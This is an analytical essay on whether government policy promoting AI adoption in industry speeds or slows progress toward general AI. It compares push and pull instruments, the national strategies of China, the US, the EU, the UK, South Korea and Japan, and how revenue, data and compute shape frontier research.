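# Does application-driven industrial policy slow or speed progress toward general AI?

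## What is being compared, and what would count as faster progress?

Application-driven industrial policy is government action to put artificial intelligence to work in existing industries and services. For example, a ministry might pay part of the cost when a factory installs AI to inspect its products. A different policy is to build the most capable system first and expect uses to follow, as when a ministry gives a laboratory thousands of chips to train a general model that can be used for many tasks. It is an open question which policy brings general AI sooner, which teaches people more about making such AI safe, and which does more to hurry rival countries and firms.

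South Korea supports both industrial applications of AI and the development of frontier models, meaning the most capable general models at a given time. Its industry ministry has helped 245 firms turn their plants into "AI factories", and one of its officials presented results at a forum in November 2026. According to 황 (2026), in the Korean news report *산업부, 내년부터 10대 업종서 'AI 자율공장' 실증 추진*, one showcase project cut the time needed to judge whether a home appliance was defective by 83 per cent. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, describes the science ministry's plan to invest 4.7 trillion won in a frontier model. Some 3.9 trillion won would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, the rest would buy training data, and participating companies must match the state's money. The government will take shares instead of making a grant, so that the public can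 share in any returns, but developers will get the chips either way.

### Push, pull and what the money builds

Both programmes are industrial policy. Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024), in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, define it as policies that explicitly aim to change the structure of economic activity for some public goal. They say these policies involve a choice of the form "We promote X but not Y", though governments usually leave "but not Y" unsaid. The definition covers support for services and particular kinds of research as well as steel and shipbuilding, but not a tax cut for every firm.

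Economists of innovation classify these measures by whether they act on demand or supply. Suppose a firm considers a project that costs C, succeeds with probability p and pays V if it succeeds. If the firm is risk-neutral, it goes ahead when pV exceeds C. Demand-pull policy raises V. *Demand-pull, technology-push, and government-led incentives for non-incremental technical change* (Nemet, 2009) describes how higher expected demand increases the payoff to a successful innovation, and with it the incentive to invest. Technology-push policy lowers C by paying for research, computing power or infrastructure, or raises p by adding to the supply of trained people and known results.

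A project that costs 100 million and has a one-in-five chance of success needs a payoff above 500 million to be profitable on average. A grant covering half the cost lowers that threshold to 250 million, while a large enough government order can raise the payoff above 500 million without a grant. A grant also shifts part of the risk of failure to the government, whereas an order that pays only for a finished product leaves all of it with the developer.

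*Innovation, technology development and transfer*, a chapter by the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, describes push as especially important early in the development of climate technologies, when uncertainty is high and inventors can keep little of the gain for themselves, and pull as more relevant later. The sequence is loose, since regulation, which counts as a pull instrument, can also shape early stages, according to the chapter.

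The tools on the demand side go well beyond buying things. Edler (2016), in *Local Needs, Global Challenges*, sorts them into five groups: the state's own purchases; subsidies and tax allowances that cut the buyer's price; training, labels and demonstration projects that make users more able and willing to adopt; help for users in stating what they need; and support for users who innovate themselves. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan (2025), in *The direction of AI innovation in the UK*, written for the think tank IPPR, draw the same line through AI policy. They put research tax credits and preferential access to computing power and data on the push side, and procurement and adoption subsidies on the pull side. Extended to the other common instruments, the sorting looks like this:

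| Instrument | What the government does | Side it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Buys AI systems for hospitals, schools or ministries | Demand; also supply if the contract pays for development |
| Adoption targets | Announces what share of firms or services should use AI by a given date | Demand, weakly unless money or officials' careers depend on the target |
| Vouchers and adoption subsidies | Pays part of the user's bill | Demand |
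| Advance purchase commitments | Promises to buy, on agreed terms, a product that does not yet exist | Demand, but the promise reaches back to early research |
| Research grants and tax credits | Pays for attempts to build something new | Supply |
| Public computing | Gives developers chips or time on state machines | Supply |
| Data access | Opens health, transport or factory records to developers | Supply, tilted towards the sector that the data describe |

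Both push and pull policies can support either general or applied AI. A government that buys its civil servants licences for a general-purpose assistant pulls on general models, while one that pays researchers to develop better weld inspection pushes an application. In Korea's older programme, a contest among national model developers, the ministry plans to give each of two finalists 1,000 chips throughout 2027, Nam reports. Each finalist may either join the frontier project or adapt its model to particular industries. The same chips could therefore support general or applied work, so the choice of instrument matters less than what the recipients build or buy with the support.

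Some measures support both AI development and adoption. More electricity for data centres, for example, makes it cheaper to train models and to run them for customers. *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious About the AI Adoption Gap*, a commentary by Shiva Goel and Matt Pearl for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes American policy as a "build-first" strategy that eases shortages of chips, energy and spectrum. It contrasts this with China's AI Plus plan, which aims for 90 per cent adoption by 2030. The commentary argues for more adoption policy and cites the car as a precedent. French and German engineers led at first but sold to a wealthy few, until the United States created a mass market by combining the assembly line with good wages and road building. This brief history concerns who won the market for cars, and it gives no reason to think that mass sales improved the engineering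 faster than research would have.

### How "narrow" changed its meaning

Developers build a narrow system for a single task or sector, such as reading mammograms or inspecting welds, while a general model learns from broad data and serves many purposes. The two used to be developed and paid for separately. A developer of weld inspection gathered weld images and trained a model that was useful only for that work. Korea's factory programme still follows this pattern. It produced 541 models, and a firm that wanted to use one factory's technology in another had to develop it again. Subsidies for such systems contribute very little to general AI.

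Many sector products are now thin layers on top of somebody else's general model. The British energy supplier Octopus, one of Jung and Srinivasa Desikan's examples, put ChatGPT into its customer service, where it came to handle 44 per cent of enquiries. The product does one job using a model that can do thousands. It is harder to establish how common this is in Britain. Among the 3,256 AI firms in Jung and Srinivasa Desikan's database, fewer than half state that they work on a model of their own, and about four in ten give no information. Because firms like to advertise proprietary technology, Jung and Srinivasa Desikan infer that a majority may be building on third-party models, but a firm's silence is weak evidence that it has no model of its own.

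The economic reason behind it is stronger, and a case from the business scholar Ethan Mollick illustrates it. The financial data company Bloomberg trained a finance model on its own high-quality data, using about 2 × 10²³ operations. GPT-4, which outside estimates suggest used about a hundred times as many, generally beat that model at financial tasks without any special training in finance.

So an adoption subsidy can become revenue for a general-model developer if the subsidized product is built on that developer's model. Public money may also make sector-specific systems more general. *韩国砸10亿美元押注“物理AI”*, a Chinese report by 李 from September 2026, describes a five-year Korean plan worth 1.41 trillion won that moves factory AI from spotting defects to controlling production. One of its two regional projects will develop "large action models" from physical laws, spatial data and the movements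 of workers and robots. Thirteen manufacturers have agreed to share their plants' unwritten know-how, and the developers intend to extend the resulting models to other firms with similar processes. Such a model would be general within manufacturing but narrow compared with a frontier model. Narrowness is therefore a matter of degree, and it also depends on which layer of a product is being judged.

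General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), here means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists eight. Language models largely drafted the review, and the researchers then checked it. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that can do "most economically valuable work". The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues test for the cognitive range of a well-educated adult across ten domains, such as reasoning and memory. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent on their scale and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. "Transformative AI", a term from the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky, means AI that changes the economy or society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

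The choice of definition decides part of the question in advance. If general AI means an economic upheaval, then policies that spread AI through the economy hasten it almost by definition. If it means cognitive ability, diffusion counts only when it brings money, data, ideas or better tools back to research. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the moment when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its wide deployment and its effects on society. American factories took two to four decades after the first electric motors to show sector-wide productivity gains, though software may spread much faster. Adoption policy acts directly on deployment. The dispute is over whether it also makes the capability exist sooner, which is what "faster progress" means here.

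### Three outcomes and two speeds

The two strategies may differ in general capability, deployment experience and racing pressure. Deployment experience is what developers, users and regulators learn from AI in real use, including from its failures. It bears on the safety of general AI only as far as the lessons carry over, and the failures of an AI system that inspects welds may teach nothing beyond welding. Racing pressure is the incentive to cut safety work or to move sooner because a rival might get ahead. Korea's frontier project is an example of moving sooner. Ryu Je-myung, the vice-minister in charge, said that global competition had entered a completely different phase since the preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026, and a much larger programme followed. Nothing in the announcement concerns cutting safety work.

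These outcomes need not move together, and reaching general AI sooner is not necessarily good. A reader who fears it may prefer whichever policy slows it down. Goel and Pearl suspect that how quickly each economy puts its models to work may matter more than whose frontier models are better. That is a defensible view about prosperity and national power, but it doesn't address when general AI will arrive.

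Speed also depends on whether one measures it at the world frontier or in a single country. The world frontier advances when any laboratory trains a model more capable than all earlier ones. A country catches up when its own models come closer to that frontier. Korea's project aims to catch up: Nam measures it against the leading Chinese open-source models, and Ryu spoke of closing the gap with the frontier. If Korean developers went from twelve months behind to six, Korea would be a fast follower, a country that reproduces frontier advances soon after others make them, but the date at which general AI first appears might not change.

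One policy can move the two speeds in opposite directions. If a large country requires its hospitals and ministries to buy only domestic models, its own developers gain customers, revenue and feedback, and catch up faster. Foreign laboratories at the frontier lose those sales and some of the money for their next model. Dropping the rule reverses both effects. This is an inference from where the money would go, and the effect on the frontier would be slight unless the country made up a good share of the world market. If frontier laboratories were short of chips more than of money, the rule would slow them less, or even speed them up, because serving fewer customers would free chips for training.

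Solar panels show a split of this kind. The cost of a module has fallen by a factor of more than 10,000 since the late 1950s, and the IPCC chapter credits the United States, Japan, Germany, Australia and China in turn. Germany guaranteed a price for solar electricity from 2000, a pull policy that quadrupled the market and encouraged manufacturers to develop specialised production equipment. Chinese companies then built the gigawatt-scale factories. Every leading firm lost its lead within a few years, while the technology kept improving. The German policy therefore looks much more successful when judged by progress in solar power than by how German manufacturers fared.

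### The missing comparison

Claiming that a policy sped up AI means comparing the world with one in which the government did something else, which nobody can observe. Even the Korean factories pose this problem, though in its mildest form. The ministry's headline figures, a 30.1 per cent rise in productivity and a 15.5 per cent fall in defects, come from 38 projects that it chose as its best. The average may be a good deal lower, and some of the 38 factories might have installed AI without help. A researcher could at least look for similar plants that received no support. Such a comparison is harder for general capability, because there is a single world frontier and the few countries near it differ in chips, capital and talent as well as in policy.

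Comparing countries or industries that received more support with those that received less does not get around this, for a reason that Juhász and colleagues set out in a small model. Let A stand for an industry's potential growth, θ for the share of it that a market failure destroys, and s for a subsidy that offsets the failure. Growth is then

g = (1 − θ(1 − s))A − φα(s),

where φα(s) is the cost of running the subsidy. That cost climbs ever more steeply as s rises, and φ is larger for less capable governments. A government that cares only about growth subsidises most where θ is largest, but because subsidies are costly it never removes the whole failure, and the industries with the most support still lag.

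Some invented numbers illustrate this. Take A = 10, φ = 20 and α(s) = s²/2, for which the best subsidy is half of θ. An industry with a small failure, θ = 0.2, receives a subsidy of 0.1 and grows at 8.1. An industry with a large failure, θ = 0.8, receives 0.4 and grows at 3.6. An observer who sees only subsidies and growth rates will conclude that subsidies slow growth, although the second industry would have grown at 2 without its subsidy. A government that cares only a little about growth and hands out subsidies mostly to reward its friends produces the same downward slope, so the observer cannot tell the two governments apart from these data.

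It is easy to misjudge AI policy by looking only at spending and the remaining gap. Korea is spending heavily on a frontier model because it is behind. If it is still behind in 2030, the figures will show high push spending and a persistent gap, whether the project failed or halved the gap.

Occasionally an event outside a government's control changes the conditions for an industry and provides a better comparison. Réka Juhász used a nineteenth-century blockade against Britain, which disrupted trade, to test the old argument that a young industry needs protection before it can compete, and found that the mechanism was real and powerful. But as Juhász and colleagues concede, such natural experiments distribute protection more or less at random, while governments choose which industries to protect. These experiments are therefore good evidence that a mechanism exists, but much weaker evidence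 that a government can use it. An opponent of industrial policy can accept a favourable result and reply that real officials will choose badly, while a supporter can dismiss an unfavourable one because nobody proposed subsidising at random.

A claim about AI that rests on only one kind of evidence is plausible at best. Economic theory can identify ways that demand might speed or slow general research, and natural experiments can test some of them in other industries. Only the records of earlier technology programmes and today's AI firms can begin to show whether those effects matter at AI's present scale, but case histories cannot rule out that the same thing would have happened anyway.

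## Which governments follow which strategy?

The usual view that China pursues applications and the United States pursues the frontier is a fair account of what their leaders talk about but a poorer guide to what they spend money on. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios article, describes Chinese officials intent on spreading AI through every level of their economy and Americans intent on building superior AI first. But Chinese ministries also support chips and model research, and American agencies also buy AI for their own staff.

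### What China's plans order

China's government published its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017, with the goal of global leadership in AI by 2030. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how officials carried it out. The science ministry took charge, appointed advisory committees and directed money to both basic research and applications. Officials also turned existing government venture funds towards AI, which brought investment to inland regions where private funds had little presence. Provinces and cities wrote their own strategies and competed for firms with subsidies. China's share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups jumped from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017, though the plan can explain only part of that rise because it came out in late July. Leaders at the time thought of AI mainly as computer vision, speech recognition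 and factory automation, and Chinese firms did best in narrow systems of those kinds.

China's current programme dates from August 2025, when the State Council (2025), the country's cabinet, sent its opinions on the "AI Plus" initiative to every ministry and province. Such opinions are instructions that the recipients turn into more detailed measures. The AI Plus opinions cover six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Some items are fairly concrete, such as AI-assisted diagnosis and AI for breeding crops. Others, such as emotional companionship, would be hard for any official to carry out.

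The opinions are best known for their targets for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents, meaning software that carries out tasks by itself. The rate should exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Commentators often present these as targets for the whole economy, as in the title of Singer (2025), *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*. The State Council's wording is narrower and vaguer. Its examples of smart devices include cars, phones, home appliances and wearables, so on one reading, sales of new phones would bring the targets closer even if no factory changed how it works. Sheehan reports in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that several people, some of them Chinese experts in law or policy, gave conflicting answers when asked whether the percentages apply to the six areas or to the entire economy.

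The second half of the opinions covers supply, which summaries often omit. The State Council asks for research on basic theory and new model architectures, cheaper ways to train and run models, better chips and very large computing clusters. It wants universities to give students credit for open-source work and companies to use stock options to keep their researchers. It promises more public money, long-term capital and state procurement, but doesn't name a sum. It calls its approach to data "application-oriented", which suggests that sector datasets will come before the broad datasets that general models need.

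Plans for single industries are easier to check. *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, a Chinese plan translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists targets for 2027. It calls for manufacturers to make deep use of three to five general-purpose large models, with specialised models for every branch of industry. It also calls for 1,000 industrial agents, 100 good industrial datasets, 500 typical uses that others can copy and 1,000 benchmark companies. Korean firms had to redevelop their factory models for each new plant, whereas China's planners want a few general models to serve all of manufacturing. Some of the demand for industrial AI should therefore reach the developers of general models. The weakness is that a ministry can meet a target of 1,000 agents whether or not anyone finds them useful.

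In September 2026 China's industry ministry added a plan for software. 闫 (2026) reported in *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge*, for the state news agency Xinhua, that the ministry wants more than 20,000 major software companies to use AI coding tools and development platforms by 2028. It also wants 100 model applications of agent-based software and at least five good open-source projects. The coding-tools target is the adoption target closest to AI research, because the people who build models use coding tools too.

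The *15th Five-Year Plan*, which China's legislature approved in March 2026 and which runs to 2030, ranks above these documents. According to *China's AI Policies*, a draft survey by Jernite, Chen and colleagues that covers policy up to May 2026, the law requires ministries and local governments to make arrangements that fit the plan. The central budget must also give priority to the major tasks and projects the plan names. In the chapter on original research, planners promise to combine "technology-driven and demand-pull approaches", which are nearly the textbook names for the two sides of innovation policy.

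The plan's AI chapters support both the supply of AI and the demand for it. On the supply side, planners list chips, basic software, model architectures and interpretability research, and they order feasibility studies for very large computing clusters. They also encourage the state to buy and lease computing services, which gives data-centre owners a customer. On the demand side, they repeat the six areas of AI Plus and expect valuable uses to drive both the deployment and the improvement of models. Total spending on research and development should grow by more than 7 per cent a year. But none of the plan's twenty headline indicators measures AI. The closest is the share of GDP from the digital economy's core industries, which should rise from 10.5 to 12.5 per cent. Planners class that target as "anticipatory", whereas those for grain and carbon emissions are "binding".

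China gives chips some of its firmest support, much of it through incentives for buyers. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments from Stanford University, Charles Sun cites a finance ministry proposal to favour domestic products by 20 per cent when officials compare bids. Energy subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres that install Chinese AI chips. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, an article for the Berlin think tank MERICS, cites a Bloomberg report of plans for up to 500 billion yuan in further subsidies to chip companies. These measures enlarge the market for Chinese chips but do less for the companies that train models on them, and can slow those companies down. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Chinese laboratories at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in summer 2026 still wanted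 more high-end chips and were spending engineering time adapting their models to domestic ones.

### How a vague plan moves money

Few of these documents say who must spend how much. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI governance at the Carnegie Endowment, explains how they can still have large effects through what he calls "call-and-response". The leadership names a technology as a priority. Local officials conclude that doing almost anything to advance it will earn them better performance marks and faster promotion. They commission projects, found research centres and hand out subsidies, and private companies and investors rush in, hoping for large profits.

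In response to the 2017 plan, a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan (about 1.3 billion dollars) into an AI venture fund and offered 5 million yuan in research subsidies to each firm that moved there. An engineering university in Shandong also responded by opening a centre for medical and marine AI. Sheehan thinks many such projects are plainly wasteful individually, but that a campaign can still pay off if the technology has enough uses and economic value. He followed both the 2017 plan and the 2015 "Internet Plus" campaign closely, talked with entrepreneurs, investors and students, and became convinced that both made a material difference. This is an informed impression, and he concedes that nobody can fully separate what a plan did from what the industry would have done anyway.

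He doubts AI Plus will do as well with this method, which needs officials with money to spend and investors who trust the government's lead. He finds both in short supply. Fiscal revenue fell from about 25 per cent of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19 per cent in 2025 as income from land sales shrank, and some local governments were struggling to pay their staff. Investors put about 25 billion dollars into Chinese AI companies in 2021 but only 8.6 billion in 2024, and 5.7 billion between January and early September 2025. Many were wary after the crackdown on technology companies. Singer, who makes much the same case, reports 4.7 billion dollars for the second quarter of 2025 alone. The two evidently count different things, but both describe a market far below its peak.

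AI is also harder to adopt than the platforms of the Internet Plus campaign. A restaurant or nail salon could join an existing platform and take orders and payments almost at once, but an AI system has to fit into the work itself. Singer gives the example of a hospital, which may need months or years of development before a model can handle its medical routines, legal duties and existing software. That development needs funding, and specialised start-ups are short of patient investors. The Party can most easily order state-owned enterprises to adopt AI, but they are not known for technical skill.

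Sheehan also gives the case for the plan. The cities and provinces that matter most for AI, such as Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, have more money than others. Chinese robot makers work close to the factories that would use their machines, so they can test and revise quickly. He also describes "policy as permission", in which the State Council's backing, at almost no cost, lets officials try something new with less fear of punishment if it fails.

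Data may be the most important item on Sheehan's list of favourable factors. The State Council wants copyright rules that suit AI development and the lawful release of publicly funded copyrighted works. Sheehan expects judges to notice, and Chinese courts still have major cases pending on whether developers may train models on protected works. If the judges favour developers, general models will benefit at least as much as factories, because those models learn from broad text and images. The adoption policy would then have helped frontier research by improving access to training data, not through adoption itself.

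On balance, Sheehan is skeptical of the plan. He thinks such documents have most of their effect within about two years, in this case by late summer 2027. If China spreads AI quickly over the next decade, he would credit an economic recovery, cheaper integration and the persistence of Chinese entrepreneurs.

Some of the missing money has since appeared. Paul Triolo notes in the DigiChina forum that Chinese AI and chip companies sold shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong around the turn of 2026. Large banks also increased lending to technology firms, some aiming for about 30 per cent growth in loans to innovative companies. Sheehan's favourable case included better stock-market exits for investors, so this is some evidence against his conclusion. But the money goes to makers of chips, models and robots, and it doesn't help a county hospital buy an AI system when it cannot pay its existing suppliers.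 If local budgets stay tight, a programme meant to create demand for AI may mostly fund the companies that supply it.

### Whether Beijing is trying to build AGI

Observers disagree about the aim of China's AI policy. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a committee of the US Congress, states flatly that Chinese policymakers do not aim at AGI. In Chan's view, they see AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, that can improve many industries. Sheehan reaches a similar conclusion because AI Plus pays relatively little attention to the frontier. He accepts that the public emphasis on applications could hide an AGI programme. But he expects AI Plus to be the Party's largest effort to mobilise scarce money, chips and talent, so he takes its direction as a sign of the Party's priorities.

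The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* takes the opposite view. It treats frontier research and diffusion as inseparable, with diffusion bringing commercial value and political legitimacy while research secures control over the technology and opens the way to AGI. It cites national documents since 2017 and a series of local programmes with "general artificial intelligence" in their names.

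China's 2017 AI plan mentions general AI once, in a phrase about mathematical models and theories for data-driven general AI. Jamestown takes this as proof that general AI is a core research target. *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan 2026) calls it a passing mention, which is a better description of a single phrase in a long plan.

AI Plus gives Jamestown's argument even less support. Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* records the Chinese academic Gong Ke saying that the document mentions neither AGI nor chips. He was right about AGI, but the State Council does mention chips in its section on computing. Jamestown still sees AGI in the document, describing the "AI-native enterprises" that the State Council wants as rooted in general intelligence. In CSET's translation, the State Council asks only for enterprises whose structure and operations are "based on AI", so Jamestown's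 argument here depends largely on the word "general", which Jamestown added.

The five-year plan is better evidence for Jamestown's view. After mentioning multimodal AI, agents and robots, planners write that China should be "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Under brain science, they also promise to build a brain-inspired general intelligence system. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, which is true only if the 2017 phrase does not count. Johanna Costigan, in the DigiChina forum, notes that the government's annual work report, published the same month, omitted AGI. She infers that officials consider AGI worth exploring over several years but not urgent.

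Translation complicates the whole dispute. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI", as opposed to a system built for one task. Chan prefers the second, weaker sense and cites a 2023 article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, that contrasts general with specialised AI. But the same article says that general AI is "also known as strong AI" and describes it as reasoning from one case to another as people do. That is close to the American meaning of AGI, so the article supports Chan less clearly than he suggests.

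Some local governments in China fund AGI research by name. The clearest case is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with backing from the city and the science ministry. Its director, Song-Chun Zhu, formerly of the University of California, Los Angeles, leads research on agents with the core mental abilities of people. In 2023 Beijing published measures to pool computing power, open datasets for training, and fund research on large models and on new paths to general AI through robots and brain-inspired systems. Shanghai issued a similar programme in April 2025. The CSET report *Wuhan's AI Development* describes researchers in Wuhan exposing AI to real-world problems as a step towards general AI, which comes closest to the fusion that Jamestown describes.

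Other items on Jamestown's list are weaker. The events in Inner Mongolia and Anhui were contests for applications, and winners in Anhui could receive provincial subsidies if they set up their projects there. That is ordinary regional development policy, despite the fashionable name. Chan adds that the Beijing measures contain much the same support for computing, data and models as any other Chinese AI policy, and no prediction that society will be transformed.

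Chan also proposes three signs that would reveal a race to AGI whatever the documents contain. A government racing to AGI would import as many advanced American chips as it could get, gather the country's computing power in one place and stop its laboratories from publishing their best models. None of this was happening when Chan wrote in February 2026. The five-year plan changes little. Planners want a national computing network, but Kendra Schaefer writes in the DigiChina forum that its purpose is to send work to idle data centres. Schaefer puts cloud utilisation at about 28 per cent in China and roughly 60 per cent in the United States, a gap that arose because Chinese state-owned firms and government agencies have tended to run their own computers. Planners also promise more support for open-source AI. The studies for very large clusters are the part most worth watching, since a government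 that wanted to train one enormous model would begin there.

The evidence supports Chan and Sheehan's account of Beijing's priorities and Jamestown's account of how its policy is designed. Beijing doesn't organise its budget, chips or laboratories around AGI. But it funds frontier research as well as diffusion and expects each to help the other, so "application-first" describes its strategy better than "application-only". The ambition to build AGI is much clearer in private companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called AGI the company's destination, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects AI to go beyond AGI to superintelligence. The state encourages these firms but did not set them that goal.

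### The United States

American policy looks frontier-first mainly because American companies are frontier-first. In April 2026 Chan estimated that the four largest cloud companies planned to spend 650 billion dollars that year, and no federal programme approaches that. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends that federal agencies remove regulations that slow AI, speed up permits for data centres and power supply, and encourage open models. It also recommends regulatory "sandboxes", where firms can try out AI under relaxed rules, and access to frontier language models for every federal employee whose work could benefit.

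Martin Chorzempa, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, finds the American and Chinese plans strikingly similar. Both present AI as decisive in a strategic contest, aim to speed up its development and diffusion, and favour open models despite the safety risks. The main difference is the state's role. Washington mostly removes obstacles, whereas Beijing builds networks, data markets and a domestic chip industry.

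The Genesis Mission is the main exception to that hands-off approach. In November 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform, where researchers would train scientific models and build agents to run experiments. The order depends on funding from Congress. The mission uses technology-push methods, since the state supplies computing power and data, but its purpose is to apply AI to science, which is also the first of China's six areas. If AI for science counts as diffusion in China, it should also count as diffusion in the United States.

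Federal agencies also buy AI. In April 2025 the White House budget office told them to appoint chief AI officers and remove barriers to using AI. That August the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of other agencies, arranged for them to get ChatGPT for a year at $1 per agency, and Anthropic made a similar offer. The developers gained users and a foothold in government but almost no revenue, so such deals could hardly pay for a new model.

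Jernite and colleagues count roughly 7 billion dollars in cloud contracts from major US agencies in the 2022 fiscal year, which went largely to the few companies that also supply computing power to AI developers. They argue that this concentration lets the US government boost or interrupt the work of a small group of private companies, as its disputes with leading AI developers in 2026 showed. The government provides little support for computing outside those companies. Chan describes its help for university researchers as fragmented and wants it to fund academic work with no early commercial payoff.

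The United States and China follow different strategies partly because their developers have different resources. American developers can raise enormous sums privately and buy the best chips, while Chinese developers have less capital and face American export controls. An adoption plan suits a government whose firms cannot outspend their rivals, and nobody knows whether Beijing would still prefer one if its firms could.

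### Europe, Britain, South Korea and Japan

The European Commission's Apply AI strategy, published in October 2025, draws about 1 billion euros from existing programmes to spread AI through public administration and ten industries, including health, energy and manufacturing. The Commission has announced much larger plans for supply. In February 2025 it announced a fund of 20 billion euros for four "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each for training very large models, and in April it raised the number of centres to as many as five. Judging by announced budgets, the EU leans towards push, although its best-known AI strategy of 2025 focuses on application.

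In response to Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, the government agreed to increase public computing power for research twentyfold by 2030. It also agreed to look for promising AI tools, pilot them in public services and expand those that work. It later set aside up to 500 million pounds for a Sovereign AI Unit to support British developers. In November 2025 it promised to spend up to 100 million pounds on chips from British start-ups once the chips meet an agreed standard, which is an advance purchase commitment in the strict sense.

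South Korea has an industrial programme that looks like China's, but it is putting more money into frontier AI than into industrial AI. It divides the work between ministries. In late 2026 the industry ministry was expanding its factory programme while the science ministry prepared a frontier project with more than three times the budget of the five-year plan for factory and robot AI.

Japan's parliament passed a law in May 2025 to promote both AI research and the use of AI. Since 2024, the industry ministry's GENIAC programme has subsidised computing power for domestic developers of general models. A cabinet plan of December 2025 added a target for half the population to use AI at first and 80 per cent eventually.

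All six governments use both kinds of instrument. They differ more in who pays for the most capable models:

| Government | Supply-side measures | Demand-side measures | Who pays for the most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Chip subsidies, research on models, computing clusters, public datasets | Adoption targets, preference for domestic products, state purchases of computing | Mostly private firms, alongside state venture funds |
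| United States | Genesis Mission, faster permits for data centres, some computing for academics | AI tools for federal staff, cloud contracts | Private firms and investors |
| European Union | Public computing centres and planned gigafactories | Apply AI funds for ten industries and public administration | Private firms, with some public computing |
| United Kingdom | Public computing for research, Sovereign AI Unit | Pilots in public services, a promise to buy British chips | Private firms, many of them foreign-owned |
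| South Korea | Chips and training data for a frontier model | Support for AI factories | The state and participating firms together |
| Japan | Computing subsidies for model developers | A target for public use | Private firms, with state subsidies |

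## How could demand for applications change the speed of general progress?

Private firms pay for most of the work on the world's most capable models, even in countries whose governments talk mainly about applications. An adoption subsidy or a procurement rule therefore affects general research mostly by changing what those firms earn, how they use their chips, what they learn from customers and whom they can hire. It can also affect research by leading to better tools, especially for writing code.

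One way to compare these effects is to treat general progress, G, as the product of three inputs:

G = Rᵃ × Iᵇ × Dᶜ

R is research compute, the computing power used for experiments and for training new models. I is ideas, which come from researchers and their tools, and D is data. The exponents measure how strongly progress responds to each input. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an exponent of one half for research compute in a model of a single laboratory. In this model, halving research compute slows progress to about 71 per cent of its previous pace, because the square root of a half is about 0.71.

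Whether a policy speeds or slows general progress can depend on the exponents on compute and data. Suppose a health ministry's programme gives a developer 50 per cent more useful data but takes up 20 per cent of its research chips. With Gan's exponent on compute and an invented exponent of 0.1 on data, the programme slows general progress by about 7 per cent. With an exponent of 0.3 on data, it speeds progress by about 1 per cent.

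Multiplying the inputs together also assumes that more of one can always make up for less of another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses the case in which inputs are strong complements, so the scarcest one limits how much the others can add. A laboratory with plenty of data and no spare chips would then gain almost nothing from more data.

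### Revenue and the chips it competes for

A developer that sells access to a general model can spend the proceeds on more computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter from a research institute that tracks AI computing, describes an extreme case. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, as demand for coding tools and agents surged. The company then signed for more capacity at Amazon and Google, and agreed to pay rival xAI up to $15 billion a year for part of one data centre and all of another, which holds the equivalent of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

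The effect of revenue on the speed of research depends on how much is left after the firm's other expenses and what the owners do with that money. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) models that choice as the share of operating profit, from 0 to 100%, that the firm reinvests.

Competition pushes developers to reinvest because their models soon stop earning. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) follows 52 model versions from launch. Over its lifetime, the median version earned about as much as it would have in five months at its early rate. A developer that stops training new models soon loses its customers, so developers earning revenue in this market have a strong reason to keep doing research.

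Customers' money matters less to a firm that already has plenty. Anthropic's share prospectus shows that the company had raised 141 billion dollars and still had 131 billion in hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). An extra billion from customers would hardly have changed what it could buy that month. But its plans exceed its reserves. Forlini (2026) reports the planned spending in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, and customers or new investors will have to supply the difference. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out the danger that Anthropic has promised to pay for chips while its customers can leave at any time. A government that guaranteed several years of demand would lower that risk, which should make a developer more willing to commit to more chips.

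Customers also use chips that research needs. The prospectus, as Gan quotes it, describes Anthropic's compute as "a single, fungible pool" that serves both research and customers, and demand for it has historically exceeded supply. If the company can't get more chips, every chip used to serve customers is unavailable for experiments. Spending more doesn't immediately fix the shortage. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of delay, which would move a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035.

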